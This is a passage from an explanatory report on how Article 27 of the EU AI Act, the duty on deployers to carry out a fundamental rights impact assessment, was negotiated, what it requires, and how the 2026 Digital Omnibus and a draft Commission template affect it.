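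An earlier dispute may help to explain the choice of credit scoring and insurance. The Council's 2022 mandate had exempted micro and small firms from the high-risk list for both uses. In September 2023 the Presidency proposed removing those exemptions because, as the financial lobbies had also argued, a company's size did not determine the harm. That change concerned only the high-risk list, and the Presidency was not proposing a FRIA for any private lender or insurer at the time. The September note therefore does not show when or why these firms came into the FRIA's scope. It does show that the Presidency already accepted that both uses could seriously affect people's rights, which would have made them easier to concede than, say, hiring.

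In the final article, the extension depends on what the system is used for, not on the deployer's sector. It applies to anyone who deploys AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A bank that screens job applicants with AI does not have to carry out a FRIA for that use merely because it is a bank.

### The text of January 2024

Officials spent January 2024 on technical work, mainly aligning the Act's explanatory recitals with the agreed articles. The law firm Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024) reports that an unofficial version leaked on 22 January. Belgium, which had taken over the Presidency, circulated the official version on 26 January.

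Article 29a was now slightly stronger than it had been in November. Deployers again had to identify, under a separate heading, the groups likely to be affected, and to assess the specific risks to all of them, whereas the Presidency had mentioned only vulnerable people. The measures for dealing with harm now had to include internal governance and a way to complain, which restored part of the last element on Parliament's list. But the larger cuts remained. Deployers did not have to verify compliance with fundamental rights law, consult the people affected, publish a summary, or refrain from using a system if they had no mitigation plan.

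Belgium presented the article to the ambassadors much as Spain had. It called the duty "relatively easy to comply with" and said it would apply only to aspects that other legal obligations did not cover. The article still contained no such limit. It only required the FRIA to be combined with any DPIA that already met some of the FRIA's requirements.

Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting* reported that some governments, led by France, were still seeking changes to the Act in late January. According to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), France's last two objections concerned copyright transparency and the threshold at which a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk. Neither concerned the FRIA. France dropped both, and the ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February.

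## What does Article 27 require, and what has happened to it since?

The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, the Council followed in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. Article 29a became Article 27 in the final numbering. Its five paragraphs cover the content of the assessment, its timing, notification, the overlap with the DPIA, and a template.

### Who has to do an assessment

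Public bodies and private entities that provide public services must do a FRIA for any system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. Other deployers must do one only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

| Deployer and system | FRIA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| City that checks eligibility for welfare | Yes | Public body, listed use |
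| Private employer that screens CVs | No | Listed use, but a private deployer |
| Bank that scores loan applicants | Yes | Credit scoring counts for any deployer |
| Health insurer that sets premiums | Yes | Health insurance pricing counts for any deployer |
| Car insurer that sets premiums | No | The list has only life and health insurance |
| Privately run hospital that triages emergency patients | Probably | Listed use, if the hospital provides a public service |
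| Water utility that controls its supply | No | Critical infrastructure, even if the utility is public |

The private employer must still assign competent staff to oversee the system, tell applicants that it uses one, and usually do a DPIA. But if the city used the same software to hire its clerks, it would also have to do a FRIA.

The hospital is the hardest case because the Act does not define "public services". Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. A private hospital that treats patients for the public health system easily fits, but a clinic that sells cosmetic surgery may not. Even a public hospital does not need a FRIA for software that reads X-rays, because such software is usually high-risk as a medical device, not as a system on the Annex III list.

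It is also unclear whether a private provider of public services must do a FRIA when it uses AI for other purposes. Article 27 refers to the kind of deployer, not to the service. Read literally, it would require a private hospital to do a FRIA before using AI to screen CVs, although a bank would not have to do one for the same use. The recital's emphasis on tasks in the public interest supports a narrower reading.

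A provider can still exempt its customers by declaring a listed system harmless, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It cannot do this if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal traits such as finances or behaviour, so most software that scores welfare claimants, borrowers or job applicants stays on the list. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines on these classifications until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026).

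### What the deployer has to do

The assessment has six required elements. A bank that buys software to score applicants for consumer loans, for example, would have to record:

- (a) the process in which it will use the system, such as the point at which staff see the score and whether they can approve a loan against it
- (b) how long and how often it will use the system
- (c) the people and groups whom the use is likely to affect, such as recent immigrants with a short credit history
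- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the provider's information
- (e) how staff will oversee the system
- (f) what the bank will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

Points (a), (b) and (e) require only descriptions. Most of the judgement is in (d), where the bank must work out how the software could harm the people it has identified. The bank cannot just copy the provider's account, which would not cover its own customers or lending rules.

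Parliament's rules on first use and on relying on earlier assessments remain in Article 27. The deployer must update the information if it considers that any of the six elements has changed.

The deployer must then send the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard template. For banks and insurers, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The authority does not have to approve the assessment, and the deployer does not have to wait for a reply.

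If an authority has allowed urgent use of a system before its conformity check, the deployer must still do the impact assessment but may be exempt from sending the results.

### What was left of Parliament's text

| Parliament's Article 29a (June 2023) | The Act as adopted (2024) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every deployer of an Annex III system | Public bodies, private providers of public services, credit scoring, life and health insurance | Weakened |
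| Purpose of the use | Process in which the deployer will use the system | Kept |
| Where and for how long | How long and how often | Partly kept |
| People and groups likely to be affected | Same | Kept |
| Compliance with fundamental rights law | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Foreseeable impact on rights, and specific risks to vulnerable people | Specific risks of harm to the people and groups identified | Weakened |
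| Harm to the environment | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Detailed plan to mitigate the harms | Measures to take if the risks materialise | Weakened |
| Human oversight, complaints and redress | Human oversight, internal governance and complaints | Mostly kept |
| No use without a mitigation plan | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Six-week consultation | A suggestion in recital 96 | Dropped as a duty |
| Public summary by public authorities and gatekeepers | Public summary by public authorities, except in policing and migration | Weakened |
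| New assessment when the old one no longer holds | Update of the information | Weakened |
| Notice to the authority during the assessment | Results sent to the authority afterwards | Strengthened |
| FRIA and DPIA done together | FRIA complements the DPIA | Reworded |

Article 27 does not require publication, but part of Parliament's publication duty survived elsewhere in the Act. Article 49 requires public authorities to register their use of Annex III systems in an EU database, again with an exception for critical infrastructure. Under Annex VIII, the entry must include a summary of the FRIA's findings and, where relevant, of the DPIA. A resident could therefore look up a summary of what the city in the first example had found.

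The same resident could not look up the police's findings. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section of the database, and the deployer does not have to enter a summary even there. Banks and insurers do not have to publish their findings either, unless they act on behalf of a public authority.

### What happens if the assessment turns out badly

Article 27 does not prevent a deployer from using a system that its assessment finds likely to cause harm. A bank could conclude that its software will probably refuse many creditworthy immigrants, describe how they can complain, and still meet the article's requirements.

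The Act comes closest to requiring a stop in Article 26, which sets out the general duties of deployers. If a deployer has reason to consider that a system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend the use and inform the provider and the authority. The Act takes its definition of such a risk from product safety law, where it means a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A candid FRIA could give the deployer reason to suspend, but the Act does not make this connection explicit, and Article 26 refers only to suspending a use, not to refraining from starting one. The duty to suspend also gives deployers a motive to write as little as possible about serious risks in the FRIA.

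The authority can investigate a risky system and order the deployer to correct the problem or stop, even if the system otherwise complies with the Act. Equality and data protection law still apply, so a FRIA cannot make a discriminatory lending policy lawful. The authorities' resources will partly determine whether they read the assessments. In a press release, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) called on governments to give the authorities enough money, staff and technical support.

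The penalties are also weaker than for other duties. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 26, but not for breaches of Article 27. Each member state has to set its own penalties for failing to do a FRIA, and can decide whether to fine public bodies. A bank that skips the assessment may therefore face a large fine in one country and a small one in another.

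### Judgements on the adopted law

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, called the duty a step forward but criticised its "limited scope" and "minimal procedural safeguards". The cases above support the complaint about scope. The Act classifies hiring software, which can keep people out of work, as high-risk, yet most employers who use it do not have to carry out a FRIA.

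CECU also wanted the people affected to have a real part in the assessment. Recital 96 of the EU AI Act says that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", such as representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate and especially in the public sector. This is only a suggestion, because a recital cannot create a duty that the article lacks. The burden of a six-week consultation could justify a shorter or simpler procedure for routine purchases, but it does not justify letting a city consult nobody about software that decides on welfare claims.

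The European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), tried to fill some of the gaps through the Commission's template. In April 2025 it recommended public consultation on the template, separate guidance, and a requirement that the people doing a FRIA have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does. It also asked the Commission to stress that the main purpose is to prevent violations. Article 27 only partly reflects that purpose. The deployer must do the assessment before the first use, but point (f) concerns what the deployer will do once something has gone wrong.

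Mantelero again concentrates on the lack of a method. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but Article 27 does not require deployers to estimate either. In Mantelero's own model, the assessor considers each right separately and rates the likelihood and severity of harm. Likelihood depends on the probability of harm and how many people are exposed, and severity depends on how grave the harm is and how hard it would be to reverse. The assessor combines the two ratings, then repeats the assessment after choosing countermeasures to see what risk remains.

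For the bank, a wrongful refusal that staff correct within a day would rate lower than one that leads to a family losing its home, even if both were equally likely. Rating each right separately also prevents a gain in one, such as privacy, from offsetting discrimination. The ratings still depend on judgement, and two assessors could disagree, but a reader could see where they differed.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives similar advice to researchers with EU funding. It separates planning, scoping and risk identification from risk analysis and management, and includes a part on participation. Deployers under Article 27 do not have to follow the advice because it is not official EU guidance.

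Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar, argued in 2025 that Article 27 sets a minimum that member states may exceed. The Act gives this view some support, since it expressly allows national laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. But its first recital says that member states may not restrict the use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. A government could probably order its own agencies to do fuller assessments, because it would be organising its own administration. A law that requires every private employer or car insurer to do a FRIA would be easier to challenge.

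The disagreement reflects two aims of the Act, which Marion Ho-Dac describes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026). The Act is part of the EU's product safety policy, which sets common rules for a single market, but protecting fundamental rights is also a primary objective. Common rules leave little room for national additions, whereas minimum standards of protection usually allow them.

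### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

Article 27 was supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the Act and postpone some of its rules. The final version appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The new law postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including the FRIA, until 2 December 2027.

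Lawmakers agreed to the delay because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities, according to a June 2026 document from the Council of the European Union. The late standards mainly affect providers, who need them to build and check their products. Even without the standards, deployers can consider how their software might harm people, but they need an authority to notify and a template to fill in. Without the delay, deployers would have had to submit this template, which the Commission had not published even in draft by August 2026.

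Some systems may be exempt for longer, because the Act excludes high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this covers further units of the same type and model. The exemption applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers. A bank that buys an unchanged credit-scoring product in 2029 may therefore not need a FRIA if the provider first sold the product before December 2027. The exemption is more limited for public authorities, because the 2024 Act required systems intended for their use to comply by August 2030 in any case.

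The Omnibus also changed Article 27, at Parliament's request. A negotiating table in a Council note of 17 April 2026 shows that neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's mandate amended the article. Parliament, with new members since the 2024 election, wanted to rewrite the paragraph on the DPIA. Where a DPIA already met one of the FRIA's requirements, the deployer would have to cite the relevant section of the DPIA in the FRIA or copy it there. By April, the negotiators had made this optional. They later added that the template must also allow such references.

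A draft of the provision from before the EU AI Act's adoption required deployers to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) "in conjunction with" the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In the 2024 Act, this became "shall complement", which left unclear whether a deployer could write up only what the DPIA had missed. The 2026 wording is clearer. The deployer can reuse material from the DPIA but must still produce an assessment with all six elements.

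The text only partly justifies EDRi's fear that the references would narrow the FRIA to data protection risks. A deployer can refer to the DPIA only where it already meets the requirement. If the bank's DPIA considered data leaks but not wrongful refusals, referring to it would not satisfy point (d). The danger is more practical, because a hurried bank may include the reference anyway and the supervisor may not check.

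The Act lets equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documents about high-risk systems. Under the Omnibus, they request these from the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They keep any powers they have under other laws to ask the deployer directly. This change could help an equality body obtain a bank's FRIA. The Omnibus kept the public summaries and shortened only the database entries for listed systems that providers have declared not to be high-risk.

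### The draft template

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The consultation runs until 15 January 2027. The Commission's AI Office drafted the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template follows the order of the six elements in Article 27 and includes questions to guide deployers through them. Deployers will have to use the final version, and the Commission plans to turn it into an online tool.

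The questions in a template can influence the quality of an assessment, although they cannot restore the duties that the negotiators removed. A deployer can answer a question that covers only "risks" in one sentence, but has to do something closer to what Mantelero proposes when the questions cover who might suffer each harm, how likely the harm is, and whether it is reversible.

An explanatory notice accompanying the draft gives guidance on which deployers must do a FRIA, when they must do it, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. The guidance on which deployers are covered matters most for private hospitals, schools and housing companies, which need to know whether they provide a public service. The guidance on the provider's obligations addresses the industry's 2023 complaint that deployers would merely repeat the provider's work. The notice may settle these points in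 practice, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the article.

The AI Office also invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems, with applications due by 4 December 2026. If too many apply, it will choose a mix of uses, sizes and countries. The tests should show whether a small town can complete the form without outside help, which remained unclear throughout the lobbying of 2023. Only deployers can apply, so claimants, borrowers and the groups that represent them will have to give their views through the public consultation.
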